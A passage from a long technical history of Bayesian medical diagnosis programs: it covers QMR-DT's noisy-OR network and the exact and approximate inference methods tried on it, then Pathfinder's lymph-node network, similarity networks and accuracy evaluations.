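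Heckerman and Shwe (1993), in *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults*, gave it that chance with 20 CPC cases from the *American Journal of Medicine*. In 11 of these, pathologists had found more than one disease. The researchers compared three ways of calculating, all with QMR-DT's probabilities:

- Simple Bayes assumes that the patient has exactly one disease.
- Multimembership Bayes allows several diseases but considers each one separately, as if the others had no bearing on it.
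- Noisy-OR allows several diseases and lets them compete to explain a finding.

In the example with diseases A and B, noisy-OR lowered the probability of A from 0.49 to 0.02 once a separate test confirmed B. Multimembership Bayes would leave it at 0.49 because its calculation for A doesn't include B. Simple Bayes would set it to zero, and so would miss any patient who has both diseases.

The real cases followed the same pattern, and the size of the effect surprised Heckerman and Shwe. In the first case, which had four correct diagnoses, noisy-OR gave five diseases a probability above 0.5. Multimembership Bayes put 43 of the 50 leading diseases above 0.5, and simple Bayes put none there. Noisy-OR matched the pathologists' diagnoses most closely overall, although simple Bayes did better in some single-disease cases.

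This result also applies to QMR, because its scoring is mathematically equivalent to multimembership Bayes, according to Heckerman and Shwe. A QMR score therefore doesn't account for the other diseases on the list. This affects a ranking less than a probability, since inflating every disease's score can leave the order much the same. That may partly explain why QMR performed about as well as QMR-DT on the teaching cases.

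Noisy-OR still ranked the correct diagnosis 74th, 116th and 212th in three of the nine cases with a single disease. Heckerman and Shwe point out that a pathologist's diagnosis isn't always the best conclusion from the evidence available beforehand. An autopsy may reveal a rare disease in a patient whose earlier findings suggested a more common one. This is a reasonable explanation when the correct diagnosis ranks fifth, but it is less convincing when it ranks 212th.

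### A probability of 0.99 for the wrong disease

*An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation on a Large, Multiply-Connected Belief Network* (Shwe and Cooper, 1990) reports another such error in enough detail to suggest a cause. The patient had five diseases, including a narrowed mitral valve in the heart and secondary pulmonary hypertension, which is high pressure in the arteries of the lungs caused by another disease. QMR-DT gave the narrowed valve a probability of 0.80. But it ranked primary pulmonary hypertension, the form with no known cause, first with a probability of 0.99, and the correct secondary form 211th with a probability of 0.00066.

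A narrowed mitral valve is a well-known cause of secondary pulmonary hypertension, so a physician who thought the valve was narrowed would naturally prefer that diagnosis to the primary form. QMR-DT had no arrow from the valve disease to secondary pulmonary hypertension. The two forms of pulmonary hypertension presumably had similar profiles in the network, so once one had explained the findings, the other had little left to explain. If so, the network applied its assumptions correctly, and the error came from the assumption that diseases are independent.

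An auditor who knew the model's explicit assumptions could look at the result, recognize the missing arrow and say what to add, as Shwe and colleagues had done for the patient on the pill. The causes of INTERNIST-1's failures were harder to isolate, because its points, partitioning rule and conclusions all affected one another.

The list would be much harder to use before knowing the answer. A patient with 50 findings may violate several assumptions at once, and a doctor who knows that they are sometimes false still can't tell which of them has distorted the probability, or in which direction. A probability of 0.99 doesn't show whether the network is missing an important arrow. A physician might also trust it more than an INTERNIST-1 score of 60, because that score isn't presented as the chance that the patient has the disease.

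Researchers outside the group had less data to work with. *Recognition Networks for Approximate Inference in BN20 Networks* (2001) describes a test network that its author built from QMR-DT's published statistics, such as the range of its leaks. That was enough to test an algorithm, but checking whether lung cancer's link to smoking was reasonable would require QMR-DT's actual numbers.

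## QMR-DT: computing the answer

The network with diseases A and B needed a table of four rows, one for each combination of diseases. With 534 diseases, the table would have 2⁵³⁴ rows, a number with 161 digits. Shwe and colleagues imagined a machine that did 100 billion multiplications a second, over 30 times as many as a Cray supercomputer of the period. They estimated that it would take more than 10¹⁴⁴ years just to calculate the prior probability of every combination, before considering any findings.

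Nearly all of those rows are irrelevant, since nobody has 200 diseases at once. A practical method has to concentrate on the relevant rows, and anyone checking its answer needs to know how much the neglected rows could have changed it. Researchers tried one exact method and several approximate ones on QMR-DT, and some were much easier to check than others.

### What the hardness proofs rule out

The standard exact methods for Bayesian networks group connected nodes into clusters and work through every combination of values within each cluster. This is quick when the clusters are small, but in QMR-DT they are huge because so many diseases share findings. In *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network*, Jaakkola and Jordan (2011, first published 1999) measured the largest cluster for each of 48 CPC cases and found a median of about 150 nodes, or more than 10⁴⁵ combinations.

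In 1990 Gregory Cooper, a member of the QMR-DT group, proved that exact inference in belief networks is NP-hard. A program that could always find the exact probability in a time that grew no faster than some fixed power of the network's size could also be used to solve a huge class of notoriously difficult problems efficiently. Most computer scientists believe that those problems have no efficient solutions, so a fast exact method for every network probably does not exist. According to Shwe and Cooper, the proof covers two-level networks like QMR-DT, in which each variable is either present or absent.

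In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximate inference in belief networks is also NP-hard, even if the answer may be off by any fixed amount below 0.5. Allowing an error of 0.5 would make the problem trivial, since a program could always answer 0.5.

Both proofs are about the worst case. They imply that any method will be slow or inaccurate on some networks with some evidence, but they don't identify which, and a particular network may still be easy for most patients. MUNIN, a network for nerve disorders, had over 1,000 nodes, but exact methods could handle it because of how its 2,500 or so arrows were arranged. The proofs also don't imply that approximate answers are as hard to get as exact ones. Jaakkola and Jordan point out that engineers routinely find good approximate solutions to fluid mechanics problems that nobody can solve exactly.

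### Quickscore and the cheapness of absent findings

Heckerman found an exact method, Quickscore, that takes advantage of noisy-OR. It starts from a shortcut for absent findings that he credits to Pearl. Instead of working out the chance of absence for every combination of diseases and adding up the results, the program can multiply one bracket per disease:

P(finding absent) = (1 − leak) × [(1 − prior₁) + prior₁ × (1 − p₁)] × [(1 − prior₂) + prior₂ × (1 − p₂)] × …

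Each bracket covers two possibilities: the patient doesn't have the disease, or has it but it fails to cause the finding. Multiplying out two brackets gives four products, one for each row of the old table. By multiplying 534 brackets, the program gets the sum of all 2⁵³⁴ rows without listing them.

For diseases A and B, the chance that the finding is absent is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.9992, or 0.97932. The chance that it is present is therefore 0.02068, which matches the 20,684 patients in a million from the table.

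If several findings are absent, each bracket gets more factors. For example, a disease with link probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 to two absent findings has a bracket of (1 − prior) + prior × 0.5 × 0.2. Each disease still has only one bracket, so 20 absent findings take about 20 times as much work as one. In effect, each absent finding lowers the prior of each disease separately.

Findings that are present are harder, because one minus a product is not itself a product. Quickscore gets round this by writing presence in terms of absence. For two findings,

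P(both present) = 1 − P(first absent) − P(second absent) + P(both absent)

The last term is there because the two subtractions remove the patients with neither finding twice. Suppose A causes a second finding with probability 0.8, B causes it with probability 0.2, and its leak is 0.02. The sum is then

1 − 0.97932 − 0.96413 + 0.95194 = 0.00849

To find the probability of A, the program repeats the calculation with A's prior set to 1. This gives 0.406, the chance that a patient with A has both findings. Multiplying this by A's actual prior of 0.02 and dividing by 0.00849 gives a posterior of about 0.96, up from 0.49 after the first finding alone.

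Quickscore must consider every subset of the positive findings, so three findings require eight terms, and the calculation doubles with each further positive finding instead of with each disease. It works well for a patient with five positive findings, which require 32 terms, but poorly for a patient with 50, which require about 10^15.

### Hours, years and rounding errors

On a Macintosh IIci, Quickscore took about a minute for nine positive findings. The following table assumes that each further finding doubles the time. At that rate, 12 findings would take about eight minutes, close to the roughly ten minutes that Henrion reported separately.

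| Positive findings | Type of case | Macintosh IIci | Computer 100,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Small case | 1 minute | Under a millisecond |
| 18 | Average of the 23 teaching cases | 8.5 hours | 0.3 seconds |
| 31 | Largest teaching case | 8 years | 42 minutes |
| 36 | Median CPC case | 255 years | 22 hours |
| 61 | Largest CPC case | 8.6 billion years | 86,000 years |

A computer 100,000 times faster would let Quickscore handle only about 17 more findings in the same time. That would be enough for the teaching cases but not for many of the CPC cases. The physician can shorten the wait by leaving findings out. Heckerman suggests entering the most important ones first, so that the program can stop at any point with exact probabilities for the findings processed so far. However, the omitted findings might change the diagnosis.

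Quickscore also loses numerical precision. In the example with two findings, it added and subtracted numbers close to 1 to reach 0.00849, so most of the leading digits cancelled. The probability of a particular set of 16 findings can be less than 10⁻¹⁹, while the Macintosh carried about 19 decimal digits. The true answer is then smaller than the rounding errors in the terms. Heckerman warns that results for QMR-DT typically become unreliable above 15 positive findings.

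Even a physician who waited the 8.5 hours needed for the average teaching case could therefore have received a meaningless number from an exact method. Arithmetic with more digits would fix this but run somewhat more slowly. An auditor would have to check how many digits the program carried, which is easy to overlook when the algorithm is mathematically correct.

### Likelihood weighting: diagnosing imaginary patients

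Because many useful test cases were too big for Quickscore, Shwe and colleagues relied on random sampling. Their method, likelihood weighting, has four steps:

1. Invent a patient by deciding at random whether each disease is present, using its prior.
2. Calculate the probability that someone with exactly those diseases would have the real patient's findings. This is the invented patient's weight.
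3. For each disease, add the weight to a running total for "present" or "absent", depending on the invented patient.
4. After many trials, divide each disease's "present" total by the sum of all the weights.

A million trials with diseases A and B and the first finding would roughly reproduce the last column of the earlier table, with an estimate of about 0.49 for A. With only 1,000 trials, there is a 37% chance that no invented patient has B, and the program would then give B a probability of zero instead of 0.04. The problem gets worse if the real patient has several diseases. With three diseases that each have a prior of 0.001, only one invented patient in a billion will have all three.

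Importance sampling deals with this by inventing patients who are more likely to have the relevant diseases and adjusting their weights to compensate. For example, the program could give B to half the invented patients, then multiply each patient's weight by 0.001/0.5 if B is present and by 0.999/0.5 if it is absent. With enough patients, the estimates still approach the right answer, as long as every disease that could be present has some chance of being drawn.

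To choose the starting probabilities, QMR-DT ran a quick procedure that resembled INTERNIST-1. It assumed a single disease, accepted every candidate with a probability above 0.05, removed the findings these candidates explained, and repeated the process on the remaining findings. This produced a list of about 20 diseases. The sampler gave these diseases equal starting probabilities, set so that a simulated patient had one of them on average. Every other disease got its prior probability or 0.001, whichever was larger.

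The program then learned from its own results, a technique called self-importance sampling. After 6,000 trials, and every 3,000 after that, it reset each disease's chance of being drawn:

new chance = (original chance + g × current estimate) / (g + 1)

Here g is the number of trials so far divided by 3,000. If a disease started with a chance of 0.05 and its estimate after 6,000 trials is 0.80, g is 2 and the new chance is 0.55. As the run continues, the estimate counts for more relative to the original chance.

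This saves a lot of time if the early estimates are roughly right, but it can also entrench a mistake. If a disease started at 0.001 and its estimate is close to zero after 36,000 trials, it will then appear in only about one of every 13,000 invented patients. If the early trials missed a combination that includes this disease, the later ones will probably miss it too.

### Running the same patient twice

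Running 40,000 trials for each of the 23 teaching cases took an average of 94 minutes, with a range from 46 to 173. QMR took 5 to 20 seconds, though on a different computer. Middleton, Shwe and colleagues (1991) reported these tests in the second part of the group's paper on QMR-DT. They thought the delay was temporary because many processors could share the trials, and calculated that 64 processors would cut the average time to about a minute and a half.

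A more serious limitation was that the program gave no measure of the error in its estimates. A physician who saw 0.80 couldn't tell how close it was to the true value. In small cases, the group could check the estimates against Quickscore's, and the two were similar. In larger cases, they ran the program again with different random numbers and compared the two runs' results for the ten diseases that the first had ranked highest.

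The two runs had a correlation of 0.93 over all the cases. In most cases it was above 0.9, but in case 22, a heart attack with 24 positive findings, it was only 0.61. Both runs used the same network, findings and number of trials, so the difference came entirely from chance. The first run ranked heart attack first, and a physician who saw only that run would have had no reason to doubt its probabilities for the other diseases.

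Correlation is also a lenient test for probabilities, because it would be a perfect 1 even if every estimate in the second run were half as large as in the first. The group says that agreement between runs is necessary but does not prove that the estimates are right, since two runs can miss the same combination of diseases.

The CPC cases, which had more findings and often several diseases, were much harder, and in many of them the two runs did not agree closely. The group then changed step 3 to use Markov blanket scoring. In the original version, an invented patient's weight counts toward a disease only if the patient has it. In the new version, the program splits that weight between "present" and "absent" according to how probable the disease would be, given the findings and the patient's other diseases.

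For an invented patient with neither A nor B, the original method adds the whole weight to "A absent". The new method adds 51% of the weight to "A present", because the probability of A is 0.51 when B is absent and the finding is present. Every trial therefore provides information about A, including those in which A doesn't come up.

Shwe and Cooper tested this version on two CPC cases with 51 and 50 positive findings. No exact answer was available, so they ran the program for 64 hours on each case and used the result as the reference. They then compared the reference with 16-hour runs of the full method and of the method with one component removed. The table gives the correlations for the 20 diseases ranked highest in the reference run.

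| Version | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Without the starting list of likely diseases | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Without Markov blanket scoring | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Without self-importance sampling | 0.14 | 0.54 |

The version without the starting list began from a different point and still came close to the reference, which is decent evidence that the reference did not merely depend on where the search began. However, the reference came from the same program, and Shwe and Cooper had developed the method on the first of the two cases.

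In the first case, the run without self-importance sampling, which had a correlation of 0.14, missed all the most important combinations of diseases after 16 hours and more than 100,000 trials, but still produced a complete set of probabilities. A combination's joint probability, which is its prior multiplied by the probability of the patient's findings given that combination, measures how much it matters to the answer. The best combinations that the full method found had joint probabilities of about 10⁻⁴⁴, compared with about 10⁻⁵⁷ for the best found without self-importance sampling.

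A few combinations had far larger joint probabilities than the rest, which was a warning that the estimates depended on a handful of chance draws. A program could report this warning to the physician, and it would be more useful than the probability alone. But the absence of such outliers wouldn't prove that the run had found every combination with a large joint probability.

QMR-DT's probability of 0.99 for primary pulmonary hypertension came from the 64-hour run on the first case. Shwe and Cooper's explanation, that the network is missing an arrow, therefore depends on that run having come close to the network's exact probability.

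### Searching for the best explanations

Henrion took a different approach with TopN, a program that searches for the most probable combinations of diseases. TopN compares combinations by their relative probabilities, which are easy to compute. The absolute probability that a patient has only disease A requires a sum over every combination, but that sum cancels when the program divides this probability by the probability that the patient has no disease.

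In the example with one finding, A alone is 1.03 times as probable as no disease, and B alone is 0.08 times as probable. TopN starts from no disease and adds diseases one at a time, each time choosing the one that multiplies the probability by the largest factor. Because of explaining away, a disease's factor never increases as other diseases are added. Adding A to a patient with no disease multiplies the probability by 1.03, but adding it to a patient with B multiplies it by only 0.02. So if adding a disease to a combination doesn't raise its probability, TopN can ignore that disease when looking for a more probable extension of the combination.

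The same fact limits how much the unexamined combinations can matter. Suppose the search has looked only at "no disease" and "A alone". The remaining combinations both include B, and adding B can multiply a combination's relative probability by at most 0.08. The probability of A is lowest if B adds as much as possible to the patients without A and nothing to those with it:

1.03 / (1.03 + 1.08) = 0.488

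Reversing these assumptions gives an upper limit of 0.527. The true value, 0.489, must lie in that interval, and this can be known without examining B. A longer search narrows the interval.

Henrion tested TopN on 12 teaching cases that were small enough for Quickscore, with an average of nine positive findings. TopN took an average of 18 seconds, while the sampler had taken an hour and a half for its cases on a computer about three times as fast. TopN also gave a best estimate of each disease's probability, using only the combinations it had examined. These estimates were typically within about one percentage point of the exact values.

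The largest possible error under the guaranteed intervals averaged 0.31, and in some cases it was close to 1, which Henrion calls useless. In two of the cases, the program ran out of memory after 30,000 combinations. The estimates were much more accurate than the guarantees implied, but a physician could know this only if someone had also computed the exact answer.

In the 1996 paper *Efficient Search-Based Inference for Noisy-OR Belief Networks*, Huang and Henrion (2013) propose a search order that needs less memory. They explain that the method works only if a small fraction of the combinations holds most of the probability and the program has a rule for discarding large parts of the search. They expect the first condition to be met in nearly all diagnostic networks, since diseases are rare and the best explanations will include only one or a few of them.

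The CPC cases give reason to doubt this for QMR-DT. Henrion had assumed that combinations of more than five or six diseases would have negligible probabilities. In both of Shwe and Cooper's cases, the combinations with the largest joint probabilities had about ten diseases, although the pathologists had found five in one case and three in the other. Shwe and Cooper suspected that noisy-OR might be responsible. There are far more combinations of ten diseases than of three. Jaakkola and Jordan also object that Henrion had tested TopN only on cases that Quickscore could already solve.

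### Replacing hard findings with easy ones

Absent findings are easy to handle because their probability is a product with one factor per disease. Jaakkola and Jordan's method replaces the probability of a present finding with an approximation that has the same form and is never lower than the true probability.

Suppose each disease that is present adds −log(1 − p) to a total x, and the leak adds a term of the same form. Noisy-OR then gives the finding a probability of 1 − e⁻ˣ. The logarithm of this probability, plotted against x, bends downwards, so any tangent lies above the curve except where they touch. The tangent is a sum with one term per disease, so exponentiating it gives an upper bound on the probability that is a product with one factor per disease. Each tangent's slope is a "variational parameter", which the program adjusts to make the overall bound as tight as possible.

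One line cannot fit every combination of diseases well. In the example, a line that touches the curve where only A is present gives the right probability there, 0.505. For a patient with neither disease it gives 0.26 instead of 0.01, and for a patient with B alone it gives 1.24, which is too large to be a probability. The program therefore keeps some findings exact. It first approximates every finding, then measures how much restoring each one would improve the bound, and restores the 8, 12 or 16 that improve it most. Quickscore then processes the restored findings.

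Four of the 48 CPC cases had 20 or fewer positive findings, so Jaakkola and Jordan could compare their estimates with exact ones. The exact calculation, using Quickscore, took an average of 27 seconds on their computer. The variational method took 0.1 seconds when it treated eight findings exactly and approximated the rest. The 20 diseases that were most probable by the exact calculation all appeared in the top 23 places on the approximate list. When the program ignored the other findings instead of approximating them, at least one of those 20 diseases fell below 50th place.

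This is a very good result, though on only four cases. Three of them had 19 or 20 positive findings, too many for Heckerman's original program to compute reliably, so even these exact values depended on careful handling of rounding.

For the other 44 cases, Jaakkola and Jordan needed a substitute for the exact answer. They ran Shwe and Cooper's sampler twice on each CPC case, with 400,000 samples per run. The two runs often disagreed badly, so the improved sampler was unreliable on these cases. The variational method could detect some of the failures because it gives guaranteed upper and lower limits on the probability of all the patient's findings together, which the sampler also estimates. A run whose estimate falls outside those limits has certainly gone wrong.

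Both runs fell approximately within the limits in only 24 of the 48 cases. In those 24, the two runs agreed well, so Jaakkola and Jordan used them as the reference. Finding the 20 most probable diseases would have required the top 30 on the variational list, which took 0.3 seconds to compute, or the top 70 from a nine-second run of the sampler.

These figures probably make the variational method look better than it is, because the method was used in choosing the test cases, and the excluded half may well have been harder for it too. The comparison is a good reason to prefer the method to a short sampling run, but its accuracy on the excluded cases is unknown.

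The method can also produce an interval guaranteed to contain each disease's probability. Across all the CPC cases, about a third of the intervals were tight, and nearly half ruled out almost nothing. These figures include every disease in the network, so some of the tight intervals may be for diseases that no physician would have considered. Treating more findings exactly would narrow the intervals, but rounding errors in Quickscore began to interfere at 16 exact findings.

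### An answer that never settles

Belief propagation is another standard method. The program stores numbers on each arrow that summarize the evidence from either side, and repeatedly updates them from the numbers on neighbouring arrows. In a network without loops, the numbers settle on the exact probabilities. QMR-DT has many loops, because two diseases form one whenever they share two findings. Evidence can then pass from disease A to disease B through one finding and back through the other, and the program may count it more than once.

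Engineers had found that the method worked remarkably well on error-correcting codes despite loops. In *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference* (2013, first presented in 1999), Murphy, Weiss and Jordan tested it on other networks. It did well on a network for monitoring intensive-care patients and on small artificial networks shaped like QMR-DT. On QMR-DT itself, it didn't settle in any of the four CPC cases they used, for which the exact answers were known. For nearly every disease, the probability jumped back and forth between two quite different values.

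The low priors seem to have been largely responsible for the oscillation. When Murphy and colleagues replaced them with random numbers between 0 and 1, the method settled in all four cases and its answers closely matched the exact ones for the altered network. Lowering the priors in the small artificial networks made the method oscillate there too. Every realistic medical network has low priors because most diseases are rare, so good results on a network with made-up probabilities would have been misleading.

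Averaging the two values gave poor results, because the correct probability was usually not midway between them and sometimes lay outside their range. Murphy and colleagues also tried mixing each new value with the previous one to dampen the swings. Three of the four cases then settled, but several of the probabilities were far from correct. For an auditor this is worse than oscillation, because oscillation is an obvious sign of a problem.

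### What an auditor could verify

The methods all try to calculate the same probabilities from the same network, but they differ in what someone can verify about one patient's result without already knowing the right answer.

| Method | Result | What a sceptic can verify | Main weakness on QMR-DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickscore | Exact value | A second program should give the same number, apart from rounding | Time doubles with each positive finding, and rounding errors grow |
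| TopN | Estimate and guaranteed interval | The true value is inside the interval | Some intervals cover nearly everything from 0 to 1 |
| Variational method | Estimate and, if wanted, guaranteed interval | The true value is inside the interval | Nearly half the intervals for CPC cases are vacuous |
| Likelihood weighting | Estimate | Another run gives a similar number | Two runs can make the same mistake |
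| Loopy belief propagation | Estimate, if it settles | Only whether it has settled | It oscillates, and forcing it to settle can give wrong values |

TopN and the variational method guarantee their bounds but not their best estimates. A physician who sees an estimate of 0.80 with guaranteed bounds of 0.10 and 0.95 knows that the program has established very little, although 0.80 may be almost exactly right. The sampler would report only the 0.80, which might be just as accurate, but the physician would have to run the case again to get even weak evidence of its accuracy.

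Guaranteed intervals can be useful even when they are wide, because a treatment decision may depend only on whether a probability is above some threshold. In Heckerman and Horvitz's example, a 0.01 probability of syphilis may be enough to justify considering penicillin, since the drug has few side effects and the untreated disease is serious. For a more dangerous drug, the threshold might be 0.3. An interval from 0.02 to 0.25 leaves the probability of the disease uncertain, but it is entirely below 0.3, so it rules out giving the more dangerous drug for that disease alone.

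Heckerman and Horvitz proposed using upper limits in this way to rule out treatments before a fuller analysis. They acknowledged that the program could wrongly discard a drug that treats two diseases, each just below its threshold, because the combined benefit might outweigh the side effects. They expected such cases to be rare and planned to check once they had built enough of the treatment model.

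## Pathfinder: a narrower network that could be computed exactly

Pathfinder's builders avoided most of QMR-DT's computing problems by covering a much smaller part of medicine. Stanford researchers, including Heckerman and Eric Horvitz, began the project in 1983 with Bharat Nathwani, a lymph node specialist at the University of Southern California.

When a surgeon removes a lymph node, a pathologist examines slices of it under a microscope to diagnose the disease. If the pathologist mistakes Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, for mononucleosis, an infection that can resemble it, the patient misses early treatment and may die. If the pathologist makes the opposite mistake, the patient undergoes unnecessary chemotherapy and radiotherapy. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) cites a study of almost 9,000 cases of lymphoma in which specialists changed as many as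 65% of general pathologists' diagnoses of certain diseases.

General pathologists can fail to recognise a feature on the slide, or recognise all the features and draw the wrong conclusion. The Pathfinder team worked mainly on the second problem.

### One disease per specimen

Pathfinder covers 25 benign diseases, 9 types of Hodgkin's disease, 18 other lymphomas and 10 cancers that have spread from elsewhere. Its findings are over 100 features visible under the microscope and about 30 others, such as laboratory results. Each finding has two to ten possible values. Necrosis (dead tissue), for example, can be absent, present or prominent.

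Because two lymph node diseases rarely occur in the same piece of tissue, the builders assumed that each specimen shows exactly one disease. This assumption leaves 62 possibilities, instead of the roughly 4.6 quintillion there would be if the 62 diseases could occur in any combination. For each disease, the program multiplies its prior probability by the probability that the disease would produce the reported features. It then divides each of the 62 products by their total, which gives the exact posterior probabilities.

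Arrows between features add only a little computation. In Pathfinder's network, the probability of karyorrhexis (the break-up of cell nuclei) depends on necrosis as well as on the disease. If the user reports karyorrhexis but not necrosis, the program has to add up the probabilities for the three possible values of necrosis under each disease. Heckerman and Nathwani's *Toward Normative Expert Systems Part II* describes how the program calculates efficiently despite such dependencies.

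The builders also assumed that their list of diseases was complete, which was reasonable because it was so long. But if a specimen shows a disease that isn't on the list, the probabilities of the 62 listed diseases still add up to 1, leaving none for the correct diagnosis. QMR-DT's leak probabilities at least allowed for findings that none of its diseases had caused.

### From rules to probabilities

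The first version of Pathfinder used logical rules and could not represent uncertainty. It also worked through its rules in a fixed order, so many of its questions to Nathwani were irrelevant to the diseases still under consideration.

The team then considered fuzzy logic, a method for reasoning with vague terms, but found that the experts disagreed on what the terms meant. One called Sternberg-Reed cells (the abnormal cells typical of Hodgkin's disease) "rare" if there were one to five in four square centimetres of tissue, while another allowed up to ten. Four specialists therefore met to agree on definitions, and Nathwani settled any disagreements. The definitions helped anyone checking the program later, because a probability for "rare" cells is hard to interpret without knowing how many cells count as rare.

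For the second version, Nathwani supplied an evoking strength and a frequency for each link, as in INTERNIST-1 but on a continuous scale from 0 to 1. The team combined the evoking strengths with a formula inspired by Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to probability that measures how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Nathwani kept insisting that his frequencies were much more reliable than his evoking strengths. The team eventually discarded his evoking strengths and calculated new ones from the frequencies and the priors.

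They then realised that the frequencies were probabilities of findings given diseases, so they could use Bayes' rule directly. They switched the program to it without telling Nathwani, who was testing the program on cases. After several cases he exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

### Three calculations from the same numbers

Heckerman tested this impression formally in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (Heckerman, 2013, first presented in 1988). All three methods used the same priors and the same probabilities from Nathwani, so any difference between their answers came from how they calculated them.

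Simple Bayes assumes that findings are independent once the disease is known. The odds-likelihood method, a close relative of the certainty factors in many medical programs of the time, also assumes independence among patients who don't have the disease. With more than two diseases, this extra assumption is usually inconsistent with the first. Suppose three equally common diseases produce each of ten findings with probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and a patient has all ten. Simple Bayes gives the first disease a probability of 0.95, while the odds-likelihood method gives it 0.57 after rescaling the three results to add up to 1.

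The Dempster–Shafer method had a worse fault in that it could not count evidence against a disease. If two findings each gave a disease support of 0.3, its total support would be 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.51. A third finding that never occurs in that disease would leave the total at 0.51, whereas Bayes' rule would reduce the disease's probability to zero.

A pathology resident recorded the features of 26 specimens, each with a different diagnosis, from Nathwani's library of referred cases. Nathwani saw only the recorded features. He gave his own probabilities for the diseases and rated from 0 to 10 how well each method's probabilities reflected his beliefs.

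Heckerman also wanted to know how much the errors would matter to a patient. He asked Nathwani to imagine having one disease while his doctors diagnosed another, and to say what chance of immediate, painless death he would accept in exchange for a cure. For minor mistakes, such as two weeks of unnecessary antibiotics, Nathwani named a sum of money, which Heckerman converted to a risk of death. These risks are measured in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of dying. A method's loss is how much more harm a patient could expect from its diagnosis than from the best diagnosis according to Nathwani's probabilities.

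| Method | Mean rating | Mean loss in micromorts | Same diagnosis as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 8.52 | 831 | 17 of 24 |
| Odds-likelihood | 7.33 | 831 | 17 of 24 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 0.03 | 10,587 | 12 of 24 |

The last row is remarkable because Nathwani had been satisfied with the Dempster–Shafer version when he tried it on real and imaginary cases. He apparently saw how bad its answers were only when he compared them with better ones, which a pathologist using the program alone would not have had.

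The table covers only 24 cases because Heckerman dropped two in which Nathwani found the list of features confusing. In the same two cases, simple Bayes and the odds-likelihood method gave every disease a probability of zero. This can happen when the reported features include, for each disease, at least one that the expert said it never produces. Leaving these cases out helped those two methods, the better ones in the comparison, although a user could at least see from the zeros that something had gone wrong.

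### Comparing two diseases at a time

Simple Bayes did well even though its main assumption, that features are independent given the disease, was false. In some lymph node diseases, for example, specimens with many follicles (round clusters of immune cells) are much more likely to have damaged sinuses, the channels between them. In 1986 Heckerman and Nathwani tried to draw a network with arrows for such dependencies and failed. Nathwani was uncomfortable judging how some features depended on each other across more than 60 diseases.

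Heckerman (2023), in *Heckerthoughts*, recalls that Nathwani found it hard to think about how one feature distinguished among all the diseases. He preferred to take two diseases and ask which features told them apart. Heckerman designed the similarity network around this preference. An expert builds one as follows:

1. Draw a line between any two diseases that people are likely to confuse. The lines must connect all the diseases, directly or through others.
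2. For each line, draw a small network as if those two diseases were the only possibilities. It contains just the features that help to distinguish them, with arrows between features that depend on each other.
3. Lay the small networks over one another. Any feature or arrow in a small network also appears in the merged one.

Heckerman wrote SimNet, a program that let the expert draw the small networks on screen and then merged them automatically. *Update on the Pathfinder Project* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1989) shows the small network for the mixed-cellularity and interfollicular types of Hodgkin's disease. It has only three features: the number of follicles, the state of the sinuses, and the state of the tissue outside both. In the merged network, arrows run from the other two features to the sinuses because all three compete for space in the lymph node.

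This method captures the features that distinguish two diseases even if the expert never compared them directly. Suppose the expert has compared A with B and B with C, but not A with C. A feature that is equally common in A and B, and equally common in B and C, must be equally common in A and C. So a feature that distinguishes A from C must also distinguish at least one of the pairs the expert did compare. Connecting 62 diseases takes as few as 61 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 1,891. In *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, Heckerman (1991) proves that, under certain conditions, the merged network also correctly represents the expert's statements about dependence.

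This guarantee covers only the merging, so a mistake in one of the small networks can still carry over into the large one. But a second pathologist could review three features and two diseases in a few minutes, which is much easier than looking for a missing arrow in a diagram of over 100 features.

### Fourteen thousand probabilities in 39 hours

The arrows between features greatly increased the number of probabilities, because a feature that depends on others needs a separate set for each combination of their values. Heckerman's second tool, the partition, reduced how many probabilities Nathwani had to supply. For each feature, Nathwani grouped together the diseases that the feature did not distinguish, then gave one set of probabilities for each group. In Heckerman's example, spots on the palate divide five causes of sore throat into two groups, so the expert gives two sets of probabilities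 instead of five.

*An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) reports how long the simple Bayes version and the full network took to build.

| | Simple Bayes | Full network |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features and diseases | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Building the similarity network | None | 35 hours |
| Probabilities needed | 16,620 | 74,854 |
| Probabilities Nathwani supplied | 16,620 | 13,736 |
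| Supplying them | 40 hours | 39 hours |

The full network needed more than four times as many probabilities, but Nathwani supplied fewer. The whole job took about 85 hours, whereas INTERNIST-1's disease profiles took person-years.

Nathwani assessed 13,736 probabilities in 39 hours, or about ten seconds each. The probabilities of a feature's values must add up to 1, so he did not have to think about each number separately, but he can't have thought about any of them for long. Some were around one in a million, far too small for a pathologist to have learned from his own cases.

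QMR-DT's builders had converted most of its probabilities from cruder ratings, many of which were based on published cases. For Pathfinder, one man estimated the needed probabilities directly, but he did so from memory. Researchers later added random errors to such probabilities to find out how precise they had to be.

### Fifty-three referred cases

Heckerman and Nathwani then tested whether the full network was worth the extra work. They took cases in sequence from those that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani, including some with badly stained or cut slices. They selected over 100 cases but had time for only 53.

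A community pathologist, Doyen Nguyen, examined the slides and entered the features she saw into both versions. She could see which features each version recommended checking next, and could consult a library of over 4,000 images if she was unsure what she was seeing. She had recently trained with Nathwani and knew most of the program's vocabulary, so her descriptions of the slides were probably closer to his than a typical user's would have been.

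The reference standard was Nathwani's opinion of her descriptions. Without looking at the slides, he read each list of features and gave his own probabilities for the diseases. He also rated the two versions' probabilities without knowing which version had produced each set.

| | Simple Bayes | Full network |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating, from 0 to 10 | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Mean loss in micromorts | 340 | 16 |
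| Same diagnosis as the reference | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 |

The difference in ratings was statistically significant (p = 0.007), but the difference in losses fell short of the usual threshold (p = 0.08). The losses depend on very few cases, since a case adds to the total only if the program's best diagnosis differs from the reference, which happened six times for simple Bayes. The mean and standard deviation that Heckerman and Nathwani report imply that one of these six cases had a loss of at least 8,500 micromorts, almost half the total for all 53 cases, so the full network's advantage would look much smaller without it.

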